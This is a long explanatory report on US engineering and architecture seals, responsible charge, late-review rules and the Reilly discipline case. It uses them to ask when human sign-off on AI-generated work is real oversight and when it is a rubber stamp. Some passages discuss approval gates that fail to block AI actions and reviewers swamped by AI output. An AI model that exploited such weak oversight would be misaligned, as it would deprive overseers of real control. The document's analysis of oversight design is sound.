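# Human sign-off on AI output and the professional seal: when approval is oversight and when it is a rubber stamp

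## The professional seal and the problem of approving machine-made work

In the United States, a licensed engineer or architect takes professional responsibility for a drawing, report or other technical document by putting a professional seal on it, with a signature and a date. The *Model Law* (2023), a template statute that the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) offers to the states, requires an engineer's seal to show the state of licensure, the engineer's name, the licence number and the words "professional engineer". The seal matters because of its legal effect. *Seals and Signatures Evidence of Responsible Charge by Design Professionals Part 3* (O'Beirne, 2024) quotes a similar template statute from the National Council of Architectural Registration Boards (NCARB). Under that statute, building authorities may accept architectural plans only if they bear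 the required seal, and a building permit for plans that do not conform to the statute is invalid.

A sign-off is a named person's recorded approval, required before anyone may use or release a piece of work. A professional seal is one kind, but sign-offs are also common far outside the licensed professions. Human review, validation or approval is the most commonly proposed safety measure for AI in high-stakes settings, according to *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of AI in policing. American licensing law is useful for examining this approach because legislatures and boards have had more than a century to work out what approvers must do before approving work, and what should happen to those who don't do it.

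### Who may hold a seal

Wyoming passed the first engineering licensure law in 1907. Before then, according to the New York State Society of Professional Engineers (NYSSPE), anyone could work as an engineer without proof of competence. Every state now regulates the practice and lets only professional engineers (PEs) seal engineering plans.

The usual route to a licence takes about eight years. Under the Model Law, a candidate needs an engineering degree from an accredited programme or its equivalent, a pass in the Fundamentals of Engineering examination, four years of increasingly demanding experience, and a pass in the Principles and Practice of Engineering examination. A master's degree can cut the required experience to three years and a doctorate to two. The candidate must also be of good character and supply five references. NCEES gave 93,869 examinations to engineers and surveyors in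 2024–25 and expected to give more than 100,000 the following year (NCEES, 2026).

Architects follow a similar path. Each of the 55 states and territories sets its own rules, but all require education, experience and examination, according to the American Institute of Architects (AIA). The Alabama Board for Registration of Architects, for example, requires an accredited professional degree, completion of a national experience programme and a pass in every part of the Architect Registration Examination. *By the Numbers* (Reidel, 2026) puts the number of architects at roughly 120,000, compared with some 865,000 lawyers and 1.9 million software developers.

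A PE licence belongs to one person, who cannot transfer it, and it is valid only in the state that issued it. A PE may seal work only in fields where they are competent, so a firm with a backlog of structural drawings cannot clear it by having its electrical engineers seal the drawings.

### Boards and their national councils

The licensing board is a state agency that grants licences, makes rules for the profession and disciplines its members. Under the Model Law, the governor appoints a mix of professional engineers, surveyors and members of the public, and the public members may never have held a licence. Anyone may file a written complaint. If the board finds that charges are warranted, the accused gets at least thirty days' notice of a hearing, may bring a lawyer and may cross-examine witnesses. A board member who served on the investigating committee cannot vote on the outcome. The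 board can issue a reprimand or a fine, or suspend or revoke a licence, and the loser can appeal to a court. In setting a fine, the board may consider the offender's financial gain, which matters for an offence usually committed to save time.

Plan stamping is the offence of sealing documents that the professional neither prepared nor supervised as the rules require. The Model Law lists it separately from negligence and incompetence, so a board can discipline an engineer for it even if the plans are sound and nobody has been harmed.

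NCEES cannot license or punish anyone. According to its *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026), its members are the state and territorial boards, and each has one vote on changes to the Model Law and the more detailed Model Rules. These texts have no legal force in a state until it adopts them. NCARB has much the same role for architects. Members of state boards created it, and it develops the licensing examination, keeps verified records of candidates' education and experience, and certifies architects who meet its standards, according to the Nebraska Board of Engineers and Architects. State rules are therefore similar but not identical, and guidance on AI is spreading in the same piecemeal way. For example, in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), the Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors passed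 an NCEES position statement on to its licensees but noted that Idaho had not made it law.

### Which documents need a seal

Generally, only final documents need a seal. Under NCEES's *Model Rules* (2022), an engineer must seal, sign and date all final specifications, reports, drawings, plans, design information and calculations that go to a client or a public agency. Working drawings can circulate without a seal if they are marked in large bold letters as preliminary and not for construction. NCARB's model statute is narrower and covers the documents that public authorities require for building permits or other regulatory approvals.

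O'Beirne's comparison shows that states differ on which engineering documents need a seal and when. The same structural calculations may need a licensed person's approval in California but not in New York. New York requires the seal on engineers' plans, specifications and reports when someone files them with public officials, but its list does not include calculations. Pennsylvania includes calculations and requires the seal when final documents go to a client or an agency. California requires a seal on final civil engineering calculations even if they never leave the engineer's office.

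Two features of these rules carry over to other kinds of sign-off. First, approval happens when a draft is released for people to build from, not at every step. Second, the approval applies to one exact version. The Model Rules require a digital signature to be under the signer's sole control and to become invalid if the data is later changed.

A professional's seal shows that the person holds a licence. The accompanying signature represents that the signer was in responsible control of the documents and that they meet the professional standard of care, according to *Engineering Seals Versus Contracts ‘Under Seal’ (Two Very Different Things)* (Brumback, 2026). A contract "under seal" is unrelated. The phrase comes from English law, when a party pressed a signet ring into hot wax to prove identity and assent. Courts gradually accepted weaker substitutes, down to the printed word "SEAL" beside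 a signature. In some places, this kind of seal still affects how long a promise stays enforceable. In North Carolina, it can extend the time for bringing a lawsuit from three years to ten, according to a legal guide on Chambers.

### Four things a sign-off can mean

Brumback's sentence contains more than one claim, and sources differ on how much a professional asserts by sealing work. The Nebraska Administrative Code gives the seal a modest purpose, to help identify the professional responsible for the work. *What a PE Says with their Signature and Stamp* (2023), a guide from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), treats it as both a legal representation about how the work was produced and a certification that the work is competent. People may mean four different things when they say that someone signed off.

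A professional seal means, in part, that the signer directed the work while it was taking shape. Engineering law calls this responsible charge, which the Model Law defines as "direct control and personal supervision". Architects have a closely related concept called responsible control.

Another is review, meaning the signer examined the work. Review can happen without control, as when an engineer reads through a finished set of drawings that came from elsewhere. NSPE holds that reading drawings after the fact, with no part in their design, does not amount to responsible charge. A busy principal might also exercise control without review, by directing a design closely for months and never looking at the final sheets.

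The signer is also liable if the work proves defective, and answers to the board and perhaps to a client or an injured stranger. NSPE's guide limits this liability to the work that the sealed document clearly identifies, and warns firms that ordinary general liability insurance usually won't cover it. The signer is held to the standard of care, which is the skill and diligence that a competent member of the profession would ordinarily use. NSPE's wording compares the signer with colleagues working "under similar circumstances at the same time and in the same locality". An engineer can therefore make a mistake and still meet the standard.

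The standard also has a weakness, because it depends on what colleagues ordinarily do. The Iowa Administrative Code's *Rules of conduct* (2025) include this comparison in the definition of responsible charge, which requires an architect to have the control and detailed knowledge that a licensed architect ordinarily exercises when applying the necessary standard of care. NSPE remarks that the standard for engineering rarely changes. That may well have been true so far, but if most of the profession began sealing machine-made drawings after a quick look, that would begin to seem ordinary. The word "necessary" in Iowa's rule gives a board some ground, though not much, for resisting that change.

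Finally, licensees have the power to refuse to seal a document. Under the Model Rules, they may seal only documents that meet accepted standards and safeguard the public. If someone overrules their judgement in a way that endangers the public, they must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. NSPE says the PE's authority over public safety, within the scope of the work, overrides the company's. The power to refuse also matters in routine cases, such as when a building owner insists that a consultant use the owner's standard detail drawings unchanged. *Seals and Signatures Evidence of Responsible Charge by Design Professionals Part 4* (O'Beirne, 2025) advises engineers in that position to think hard about whether to seal those drawings.

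The rules for professional seals try to give one person control over the work, a duty to review it, the power to refuse it, and personal liability for it. People who approve AI output often have fewer of these. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how the makers of chat systems tell users to check important answers, and how AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, stop to ask the user for permission. These users have a duty to review and usually some power to refuse, but may have had little control over how the work was done. According to the paper's summary of the European Union's AI Act, human overseers must be able to interpret a system's output and to disregard, override or reverse it. These provisions cover review and refusal, but not personal liability for the overseer.

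### When approval is a rubber stamp

An approval is a rubber stamp if the signer examined the work so little that they would have approved it even if it had been wrong. This is true even when the work is right and the signer is well qualified and means well. Most rubber stamps do no harm because most work is sound. They are hard to spot for the same reason, and because the signature on a set of plans looks the same whether the engineer spent two minutes or two days on them.

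Taken literally, the test is too strict, since no reviewer catches every fault. Even a very conscientious engineer might miss a defect in a manufacturer's test data, and it would be odd to call that engineer's approval a rubber stamp. A fair version of the test would count only the faults that a competent reviewer using ordinary care would have found, which brings the standard of care back in. The test is also too lenient in one respect, because a reviewer who refuses everything passes it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, lawyers, psychologists and others, addresses this by calling oversight effective when it reduces the occurrence and severity of harms, and by counting the risks that the overseers themselves introduce.

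Careful reading counts as oversight only if the reviewer's refusal would have changed the outcome. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a work on AI systems that write and run software, warns of approval steps that merely record a click before an action the reviewer cannot change. It recommends tracing a proposed action from the approval screen to the lasting change it makes, and checking whether a rejection blocks every path to that change and whether an altered action needs a new approval. When the author ran this test on the approval queue in their own project, the queue failed.

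### Forty plan sets in a week

Suppose an AI system drafts forty sets of building plans in a week and sends them all to one licensed engineer, who has time to study only five properly that week. The engineer is competent and honest. He or she could still physically seal all forty sets by Friday afternoon.

The drafting half of this example is no longer far-fetched. In *AI Can Draw Blueprints Now*, Gallagher (2026), who has a background in architecture, tested thirteen AI models. In October 2026 the best of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, could produce permit-quality drawing sets for simple buildings with some skilled guidance, while the strongest models that spring had produced only crude, cartoonish ones. Building Design + Construction's *AI paradox* (2026), published the same month, reports that few building firms have got far with AI on any scale, and that cost, a lack of skills and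 resistance to change are still holding them back.

Reviewing is harder to speed up. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* argues that properly verifying a general-purpose AI system's output means doing the analysis again, which uses up the time the system was supposed to save. With a narrow tool that produces, say, a risk score, a person need only judge whether the score makes sense in a wider context. The argument is probably too strong for engineering, since checking the size of a beam can take much less time than laying out the building around it, but the check still takes time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of each item as the strongest and slowest form of human control, which degrades into rubber-stamping when the volume is high.

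The engineer can seal only the plans there was time to study and hold up the rest, or seal them all and let everyone who relies on them assume that each got the same attention. A client waiting for forty buildings will want them all sealed. The question is whether rules like those behind the professional seal can keep the second choice from becoming normal, both among engineers and among the far larger number of people who approve AI output and have no licence to lose.

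## Responsible charge: control while the work is being made

Under most state rules, an engineer may seal other people's work only after being in responsible charge of it, which means directing the work while those people were doing it. The engineer with forty plan sets therefore could not make the sealing lawful simply by finding more time to read. In *Responsible Charge an Essential Concept for Design Professionals*, O'Beirne (2024) explains that statutes typically require a licensed professional to be in responsible charge of everything that counts as practising the profession, at every stage of a project, including work that nobody will seal. The requirement usually does not cover pure computer drafting and laboratory testing.

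The differences between the definitions are easier to see in an example. Suppose a junior engineer designs a steel beam for the floor of an office building, and a senior engineer will seal the drawings. The beam spans 30 feet and carries a strip of floor 10 feet wide. The junior engineer assumes the floor weighs 60 pounds per square foot and allows another 50 for people and furniture, which puts 1,100 pounds on each foot of the beam. For a beam resting freely on two supports, the greatest bending moment is wL²/8, where w is the load per foot and L is the span. The result is about 124,000 pound-feet, and the junior engineer chooses a beam that can carry it with a proper margin.

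The arithmetic is right, but the client mentioned at a meeting that the room would hold the company's archive. If shelves of paper require a design load of 150 pounds per square foot instead of 50, the load on each foot of beam rises to 2,100 pounds and the bending moment to about 236,000 pound-feet, nearly double. The floor plan still labels the room "office", which matches the calculations, so comparing the two would not reveal the change in use.

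### The national definitions

The Model Rules add four conditions to the Model Law's short definition, "direct control and personal supervision". O'Beirne quotes them from the 2022 edition, and a licensee must both meet and document all of them:

- The client makes the request directly to the licensee or to someone in the licensee's firm.
- The licensee supervises the preparation of the documents and has input before they are complete.
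- The licensee reviews the final documents.
- The licensee has the authority to make any necessary changes, and makes them.

These conditions apply equally to remote work. They rule out a senior who first sees the beam design when it is finished, because that senior had no input before then. But they set no minimum for input, so a senior who spends ten minutes agreeing the loads with the junior and later checks the drawing could plausibly claim to meet the second condition.

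NSPE's *Responsible Charge* (Position Statement No. 10-1778) is stricter. It requires the engineer to be actively engaged "from conception to completion", and either to make the engineering decisions personally or to have supervisory direction and control over the people who make them. The society therefore does not count a review of finished drawings as responsible charge. The 2019 revision was due to expire in September 2022, but NSPE was still posting the same wording in 2026. The statement is a professional society's opinion and does not bind licensing boards.

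NSPE had earlier found that a strict rule can be hard to keep. In 1986 its Board of Ethical Review, which gives opinions on engineers' conduct, considered the case of a chief engineer who sealed plans by other engineers in the firm. The chief engineer had too many projects to review each design in detail, and relied on confidence in the people hired to do the work. The board concluded that it was unethical to seal plans that the chief engineer had neither prepared nor checked and reviewed in detail. Many engineers objected that this was not how firms worked. In 1990 the board changed its position and accepted checking and reviewing the plans "in some detail", provided the engineer also directed and controlled the work. NSPE later explained that the code of ethics should not impose "an impossible or idealistic standard".

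The board had a point, since a rule that most competent engineers break will not have much authority. But it also let the usual workload influence how much review was enough. The same workload pressure is easy to find today. O'Beirne describes the principal of an architecture firm who reported sealing documents for five to ten projects a week. A forty-hour week with no other duties would allow four to eight hours for each project, and O'Beirne finds it hard to see how anyone could properly be in responsible charge at that rate.

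### The architects' version

Architects' responsible control has the same basic aim, but its wording has changed. An older definition in the *National Council of Architectural Registration Boards Rules of Conduct* required control over the documents, and "detailed professional knowledge" of them, during their preparation. In June 2022 the council's members replaced it with a definition that, as O'Beirne quotes it, requires ultimate authority over the design and technical decisions, and the knowledge and ability to "oversee, delegate, and integrate" them. The newer definition gives more room to an architect who runs a large team and leaves the details to others.

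Some states say explicitly that late review is not enough. Under the Alabama Administrative Code's *Professional Conduct* rule for architects, "reviewing, or reviewing and correcting" documents after others have prepared them does not count as responsible charge. An architect who finds the archive load and fixes the beam during such a review therefore still cannot seal the design on that basis.

NCARB's model text is less direct. In 2023 the Mississippi State Board of Architecture proposed a footnote for states that wanted clearer language. It would have required the architect to be involved before the documents were complete, and stated that "mere review" of work by people the architect did not employ was not responsible control. The Mississippi board complained that words such as "oversee" and "delegate" could be read in several ways, which would make enforcement harder. NCARB's directors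 opposed the proposal 14–0. According to NCARB's *Resolutions to be Acted Upon* (2023), they objected that the definition was only a year old, that the footnote would create competing concepts of responsible control in one document, and that most member boards did not work that way.

The vote does not mean that the directors thought late review was enough. Elsewhere in NCARB's model, the seal represents that the architect was in responsible control of the content "during its preparation". But states like Alabama explicitly ban sealing work after a late review, while NCARB's definition does not. States also keep changing their wording. Iowa's June 2026 rule lets architects seal work only if they have "direct professional knowledge and direct supervisory control", with an allowance for licensed consultants (Iowa Administrative Code, 2026).

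Engineers may soon adopt the architects' term "responsible control". NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) include a proposal to define a seal as representing that the professional "is in responsible control of the sealed document". The licensure committee described this as a clarification, but controlling a document at the time of sealing differs slightly from personally supervising the work that led to it. A lawyer defending a professional who reviewed the work late would probably point out that difference.

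### The case against reviewing only at the end

Alabama's rule excludes late review because the reviewer has neither control over the documents nor detailed knowledge of their content "throughout their preparation". Late reviewers lack that control by definition, since they can't direct work that is already finished, but this doesn't explain why control matters. Lack of knowledge is a more useful reason, but a person who studies a finished design for a week may know it better than a supervisor who visited the designers twice. The case against late review therefore depends on what the late reviewer is likely to miss.

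One good reason to involve a senior engineer early is to have them examine the assumptions behind a design. A senior who checks the finished beam sees an allowance of 50 pounds per square foot for an office, finds it reasonable and moves on. A senior who had settled the loads at the start would have had to ask what the room was for. But the late reviewer's main problem is not having spoken to the client, which a telephone call would fix. An early supervisor can also choose the wrong assumption, and may then be less inclined to question it later.

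Sometimes, though, a reviewer can't get the necessary information from the work itself, however carefully they read it. NSPE's ethics board considered a case in which a public agency chose how to repair each stretch of its underground utility lines and hired a firm to draw up the plans. The agency did not give the firm the data on the condition of the lines, then asked the firm's engineer, who had supervised and reviewed the drawings, to seal them. The board concluded that sealing them would be unethical. The engineer had controlled the drafting but not the design, and could not check whether the chosen repairs were right without the data.

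A late reviewer also doesn't know which alternatives the designers rejected. This matters less for checking whether a beam will hold than for judging later changes to the design. Suppose the junior rejected a shallower beam because the floor would have vibrated too much, and during construction the contractor proposes that same beam to make room for a duct. A senior who knew the history would refuse at once, while a late reviewer might check the beam's strength and approve it. The junior could prevent this by writing down the rejected options and the reasons, so this is partly an argument for better records.

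The hardest gap to close is that a late reviewer sees only what is in the documents. The reviewer can spot a wrong number, but nothing on the page points to a load that nobody thought to include. The archive was mentioned in a meeting but never included in the calculations. To catch the omission, a reviewer would have to make a separate list of what the floor must carry and compare it with the junior's, which means redoing part of the design. Some reviewers do this. Supervising the work doesn't guarantee catching the omission either, since a senior who missed the meeting wouldn't know about the archive.

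There are also practical reasons for the rule. Early on, changing the beam takes a few minutes, but once the architect has fixed the ceiling heights around it and the client has a construction date, refusing to seal becomes expensive and unpleasant. A ban on late review also makes it harder for unlicensed people to run a design business and pay an engineer to stamp the results. That seems to be the main purpose of the Model Rules' condition about who receives the client's request, which has little to do with whether a beam is safe. The condition protects the public from unqualified designers and licensed engineers from competition.

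A final check is still necessary. People who helped make a design can overlook its faults because they already know what it is supposed to do. The Model Rules require both supervision and a final review, and the Virginia rule that O'Beirne quotes requires critical examination of the work "during and after preparation".

### California's list of decisions

California describes control in terms of particular decisions. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Responsible Charge*, section 404.1, an engineer has enough control if he or she "makes or reviews and approves" the engineering decisions that could create a hazard to life, health, property or public welfare. The rule dates from 1977. California last amended it in 2005, and that text was still in force in January 2025. It gives six examples of the decisions reserved to the engineer:

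- which engineering alternatives to investigate, and how they compare;
- which design standards, methods and materials to use or develop;
- decisions about preparing the plans, specifications, calculations and reports;
- how to test materials or completed projects;
- whether manufacturing and construction methods, test results and workmanship are acceptable, as far as they affect the finished project;
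- how people will operate and maintain what is built.

The rule also requires the engineer to decide whether other people's design criteria and technical recommendations apply before using them. This is a sensible way to divide the work. The junior can do the arithmetic, draw the beam and look up its dimensions, but the senior must at least approve the load, the material and the method of analysis.

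The rule requires the engineer to approve decisions "prior to their implementation", in person or through communication devices, so "reviews and approves" is not unlimited permission to seal after a late review. But the rule does not define implementation. If the junior implements a decision by building it into the design, the senior has to approve the load before the junior sizes the beam. If implementation means construction, the senior could approve everything on the last day of design. The first reading fits better with the duty to judge other people's recommendations before incorporating them, and with the general requirement of independent control and direction. The second is still arguable, and a late reviewer would have a stronger argument in California than in Alabama.

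Florida's wording leaves less room for approving work after it is finished. The June 2009 text of *Definitions*, rule 61G15-18.011 of the Florida Administrative Code, requires the engineer to make the decisions personally or to review and approve "proposed decisions" before implementation, and to consider the alternatives. A decision already built into finished drawings is hardly a proposed one. The engineer must also judge both the recommendations and the qualifications of anyone making them.

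Even Florida lets engineers include standard design details from government agencies or respected manuals, after whatever analysis their professional judgement requires to be sure that using the details is acceptable practice. For example, an engineer who had no part in designing a highway department's standard guardrail can still control the decision to use it on a particular project.

In both states, responsible charge does not refer to financial liability, and a manager does not acquire it by ranking above the engineers. The head of the senior's department is not in responsible charge of the beam if they approve the budget and schedule but exercise no engineering judgement.

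### Testing control by asking questions

A board usually reviews a project long after the work is over and has to find out who controlled it. To test this, Florida's rule requires the engineer to be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions in enough detail to "leave little doubt" about his or her proficiency and involvement in the work. Possible topics include the design criteria, applicable codes, methods of analysis, choice of materials and economics of other solutions. The engineer must show that he or she made the decisions and knew enough about the project to do so, but need not defend them as if in court.

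Florida also requires the engineer to be completely in charge of the engineering and satisfied with it, to be able to review the design at any time during its development, and to personally know the technical abilities of the people doing the work. The last requirement is hard to apply to work by strangers, and perhaps harder to apply to work by software. Boards are only now settling how software fits into these rules.

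California's rule contains a similar test and specifies that the questions may be asked by people whom the board has licensed in the relevant branch of engineering and who are fully competent in the field. An engineer there can pass by showing that he or she "made, or reviewed and approved" the decisions. Florida's test is for evidence that the engineer made them, although the state's separate definition of control also includes review and approval.

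For the beam, an examiner might ask why the allowance was 50 pounds, who confirmed the use of the room, and why there is no column at mid-span. A senior who had only skimmed the drawing would do badly. The test is useful because it measures understanding, which a signature or a tidy project file can't show. It would also take little effort to use on a sample of projects.

The test is less good at separating a supervisor from a diligent late reviewer, because it measures what the engineer knows when questioned. Someone who studied the calculations all weekend and had a long talk with the junior engineer could answer most of these questions, and might do better than a supervisor who directed the work three years earlier and has since forgotten it. To show involvement in the work, the engineer needs records made at the time, such as dated notes, marked-up sketches or messages about the loads.

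### Whose work an engineer may supervise

Until North Carolina changed its rule in May 2024, a licensee there could exercise responsible charge only over employees. Tripp, the state board's lawyer, writes in *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge* that the old rule also required the licensee or an employee to handle all contact with the client, provide financial control, oversee training, and supervise everything from research to review of the product. Under that rule, the senior could not have sealed the beam if the junior had been a freelancer, however closely they had worked together.

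The board removed the word "employee", so an engineer can now be in responsible charge of work by a subcontractor or other outsider. But the rule now describes the engineer's duties more fully. The North Carolina Administrative Code's *Rules of Professional Conduct* require full professional knowledge of the work and control over it. The engineer must have the power to examine the work and to accept it, reject it or order changes, both during the work and after it is finished, and must use that power from start to finish. The engineer must also personally know the work's scope, needs and limitations, be able to answer questions about the decisions, and accept full responsibility. The licensee bears the burden of demonstrating all this, which includes keeping records, calculations and drawings.

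Employment was never a very good sign of control, because an employer can give orders and arrange training but can also ignore the staff for months. Tripp warns licensees that they can no longer satisfy the rule merely by hiring employees and failing to supervise them adequately. But a board could easily check whether someone was an employee, while checking the quality of supervision takes an investigation, so the burden of proof matters. If the senior has no record of directing the freelancer, the board does not have to prove that the direction never happened.

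Tripp also recommends an older list of ten questions by Stacey Smith, a former member of the board. Some concern the licensee's authority, such as whether the licensee can require changes. Others concern whether the licensee trained the people doing the work, knows their methods, and spent enough time during the work to understand its details. An engineer who hires a new subcontractor for every project will struggle with several of these questions, even though the rule now permits this.

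Other states had already set conditions for sealing work by outsiders. California lets an architect sign work by someone who is not an employee if the two have a written agreement and the architect directs the work. The architect must instruct that person and review all stages, using the same judgement as if they were doing the work themselves, according to the California Architects Board's *Responsible Control Within Design and Design-Build Firms* (2022). In Alabama, architects who seal work by people outside their office must keep records for at least five years showing that they controlled the work and knew it in detail.

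### The beam under each definition

The senior engineer might approve the beam's load, material and layout when the junior proposes each one, and then check the finished drawing. Or the senior engineer might stay away until the design is complete, and then spend a full day checking and correcting it. The architects' rules would not normally govern an engineer's beam, but their wording fits these facts. No board has ruled on these facts, so the table gives the most natural reading of each text.

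| Text | Approves decisions as they arise, then checks | Sees only the finished design, then checks and corrects |
|---|---|---|
| NCEES Model Rules, quoted by O'Beirne | Enough | Not enough: no input before completion |
| NSPE | Probably enough, if the senior was involved from the start | Not enough |
| NCARB's newer definition, quoted by O'Beirne | Enough | Doubtful: the senior had authority but perhaps never used it during preparation |
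| Alabama Administrative Code | Enough, with detailed knowledge throughout | Not enough, even with corrections |
| California Code of Regulations | Enough | Arguable: depends on the meaning of "implementation" |
| Florida Administrative Code | Enough | Probably not enough: the decisions were no longer proposals |
| North Carolina Administrative Code | Enough, with records | Not enough: no control over work in progress |

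The texts nearly agree about the senior who approves decisions as they arise, but NSPE's statement leaves some doubt about whether the senior was involved early enough. If the junior chose the beam's position and considered the alternatives alone before asking about the load, the senior joined the work after its conception. Most practising engineers would probably think it unreasonable to disqualify the senior for that, and NSPE allows others to make decisions under the engineer's direction.

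The main disagreement is over whether a senior who comes in late but works hard is in responsible charge. Alabama and North Carolina exclude this person fairly clearly, while California leaves room to argue otherwise. Yet this senior may be the one who calls the client, learns about the archive and replaces the beam. The senior who approved each decision as it came up might have accepted 50 pounds per square foot without asking about it, checked the drawing against that number, and sealed a beam that was much too weak. That senior would have been in responsible charge under nearly every definition, though perhaps also negligent.

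Requiring control during the work makes it more likely, but not certain, that the person who seals it will know about the archive. It also excludes some careful reviewers who do know about it. Several states have separate rules that let such reviewers seal finished work.

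## Sealing finished work that someone else prepared

A thorough-review rule lets a professional seal finished work after evaluating all of it, even if they had no part in making it. Such rules are exceptions to the usual ban on sealing work after a late review, and each covers only certain documents. They are the closest parallel in licensing law to approving an AI system's finished output, because the reviewer receives the work complete and must judge it mostly from the document itself.

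### New York's written evaluation

New York's rule is section 29.3(a)(3) of the Rules of the Board of Regents, the body that regulates the state's professions. As published by the New York State Education Department, the rule creates two offences for engineers, architects and members of related professions. The first is sealing documents without having either done the professional work in them or thoroughly reviewed it. The second is sealing other people's documents without preparing and keeping a written evaluation of them. An engineer who studies someone else's plans for a week and then seals them without writing an evaluation commits only the second offence.

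Work by the engineer's own employees under direct supervision needs no evaluation. For anything else, the engineer must:

1. evaluate in writing the professional services that the documents represent, including drawings, specifications, reports, design calculations and references to codes and standards;
2. identify the project, the documents, their source, and the person or organisation that the evaluation is for;
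3. date the evaluation, sign it and put a seal on it;
4. keep it for at least six years.

For architects, the New York State Education Department's *Sealing and Signing of Work Prepared by Others* provides a checklist for the first step. The reviewer should confirm that the drawings meet the state code and local zoning rules, and that they include, where relevant, a site plan, structural plans, floor plans, construction details and schematic plumbing, electrical and heating plans. The guideline also calls for structural, plumbing and energy analyses, some of which the reviewer may have to supply. Building officials may ask for a copy of the evaluation.

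The department has a similar guideline for engineers, *Professional Seals and Signatures*. Neither guideline has the force of law. Both let the reviewer correct the documents or add to them before sealing, and warn that anyone who seals them may be taking on all responsibility for the work, as though they had prepared it.

A reviewer who followed this checklist could still miss the archive above the floor beam, because the checklist doesn't require asking how the owner will use the room. But the evaluation must name the person or organisation it is for, so the reviewer should at least know whom to ask.

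New York limits which documents prepared by others a licensee may seal, even after a careful review. The rule states that it does not authorise unlicensed people to practise a design profession, and the guidelines give examples of acceptable cases. These include plans an owner drew for their own building, house plans a family bought by mail or through a magazine, and plans by an architect who has since died or become incapacitated. Another example is a restaurant chain's standard plans for its franchisees, which the engineer must adapt to the site.

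But an engineer who learns that an unlicensed firm has provided engineering services to a client for a project in New York should report the firm to the department. The difference between that firm and a mail-order seller is small and doesn't depend on the quality of the plans. Apparently, the seller offers a ready-made product, while the firm designs for a particular client, which is the work the licence is meant to cover.

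### The Reilly case

New York disciplined Thomas Reilly, a professional engineer, for the second offence. He had sealed renovation plans that someone else had prepared for a building in Huntington, on Long Island. The two sets of drawings were dated April 20 and June 3, 1991. Reilly admitted having prepared only one evaluation, which was dated April 13, before either set. It had no seal and did not clearly identify whom it was for.

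A panel heard from Reilly and a licensed architect who appeared for the state's Office of Professional Discipline. The panel found that Reilly had failed to keep an evaluation for each of the drawings, and that the one evaluation was deficient. It recommended a $1,000 fine and a year's probation, during which Reilly would have to complete a course on ethics for the design professions. The Board of Regents adopted the findings and the penalty.

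Reilly challenged the decision in court, arguing that the plans were meant only to get a building permit application rejected, so that the owner's side could then ask the State Board of Review for a variance. If so, nobody was going to build from them. The Appellate Division of the New York Supreme Court upheld the decision in May 1998. According to its opinion, *Reilly v. Board of Regents*, published by FindLaw, the panel had heard extensive testimony on this point and rejected it, and nothing on the plans showed a limited purpose. The court also found no merit in the complaint that the penalty was disproportionate.

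The court mentioned no error in the design and did not suggest that Reilly had failed to read the plans. It described Reilly as having "reviewed, signed and sealed" them in its account of the incident. Reilly's fault was being unable to produce the required evidence of a review. The dates show why the evidence was weak, though the court did not comment on their order. An evaluation written on April 13 could have covered an early draft, but it could not show that anyone had checked any changes made between then and June 3.

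New York's rule can punish an engineer for missing paperwork even when nobody has found anything wrong with the plans. This may seem harsh, but an investigator has no practical way to find out how carefully someone read a drawing several years ago. The rule makes the engineer record the review at the time, and a missing record is easy to prove.

The rule's weakness is that a careless engineer with complete paperwork may satisfy it. In 1991 a detailed evaluation was some evidence of work because writing one took hours. An AI system can now produce a plausible evaluation of its own drawings in minutes, with the correct project, codes and date. The regulation requires a "thorough" evaluation, so a board could still object to a superficial one, but it would have to read the evaluation closely and probably question the engineer.

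### Relying on someone else's licence

Utah's statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets an engineer seal plans prepared by an engineer or architect licensed in any state. The engineer must first thoroughly review all the work for compliance with the law and professional standards, and must make any necessary corrections before submitting the final plans to a building official or client. The same conditions apply to plans by a "person exempt from licensure", meaning someone who may lawfully do the design work without a licence. The statute does not itself require a record of the review, though it allows for further requirements by rule. An engineer in Reilly's position would therefore have a better chance in Utah, where the board would have to base its case on the review itself.

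Utah also lets the engineer take responsibility for only part of another licensee's work. The engineer must clearly identify that part, review it and correct it. New York's engineering guideline advises a reviewer who has checked only some aspects of the work to note this on the sealed documents. Stating these limits is more honest than sealing a whole set of plans after examining only part of it, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for the rest.

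The Wisconsin Administrative Code's *General Requirements and Procedures* (2025) requires a Wisconsin professional who files plans prepared by someone else to submit evidence of review with them. The original plans must carry the seal and signature of an architect, engineer or registered interior designer with credentials in a U.S. state. The Wisconsin professional attaches a dated, signed and sealed certificate, which must disclose that someone else prepared the plans, describe the work the Wisconsin professional did, and state that the plans have been reviewed and comply with the building codes. If the original designer held a Wisconsin credential at the time, the certificate must also explain why that person isn't filing the plans.

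The Wisconsin professional also accepts responsibility for supervising the building's construction. A Wisconsin official sees the certificate at once, while a New York evaluation may stay on file until someone asks for it. The certificate can be much shorter than a New York evaluation, though, because it need only describe the reviewer's work. An honest description might be a single sentence showing that the reviewer did little.

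NCARB's model regulation for architects allows an architect to seal documents for a prototypical building, such as a chain store, if an architect licensed in any American jurisdiction prepared them. The West Virginia Board of Architects defines a prototypical building as a commercial building or space that the owner intends to build in many places, and has already built in several, to present a uniform business image. The sealing architect must modify the documents to meet local requirements and keep records showing the nature and extent of the review.

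States that allow this often add conditions. The Alabama Administrative Code requires the architect to independently perform the calculations needed to verify that every element is safe, keep those calculations on file, and redraw the documents. The Texas Administrative Code requires the architect to keep a complete copy of the original design for at least ten years so that anyone can later compare it with the adapted version. A Washington state statute requires the architect to get written permission from both the original architect and the legal owner.

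A looser rule applies to work that the law does not require an architect to prepare, including information from manufacturers, suppliers and contractors. Under NCARB's *Model Rules of Conduct* (2018), an architect may seal such work after reviewing it if they "can reasonably trust its accuracy". For example, an architect can include a window maker's data on heat loss without testing the windows. The rule doesn't specify what makes trust reasonable. Presumably an architect could rely on a manufacturer's record and published tests, but not on a confident tone.

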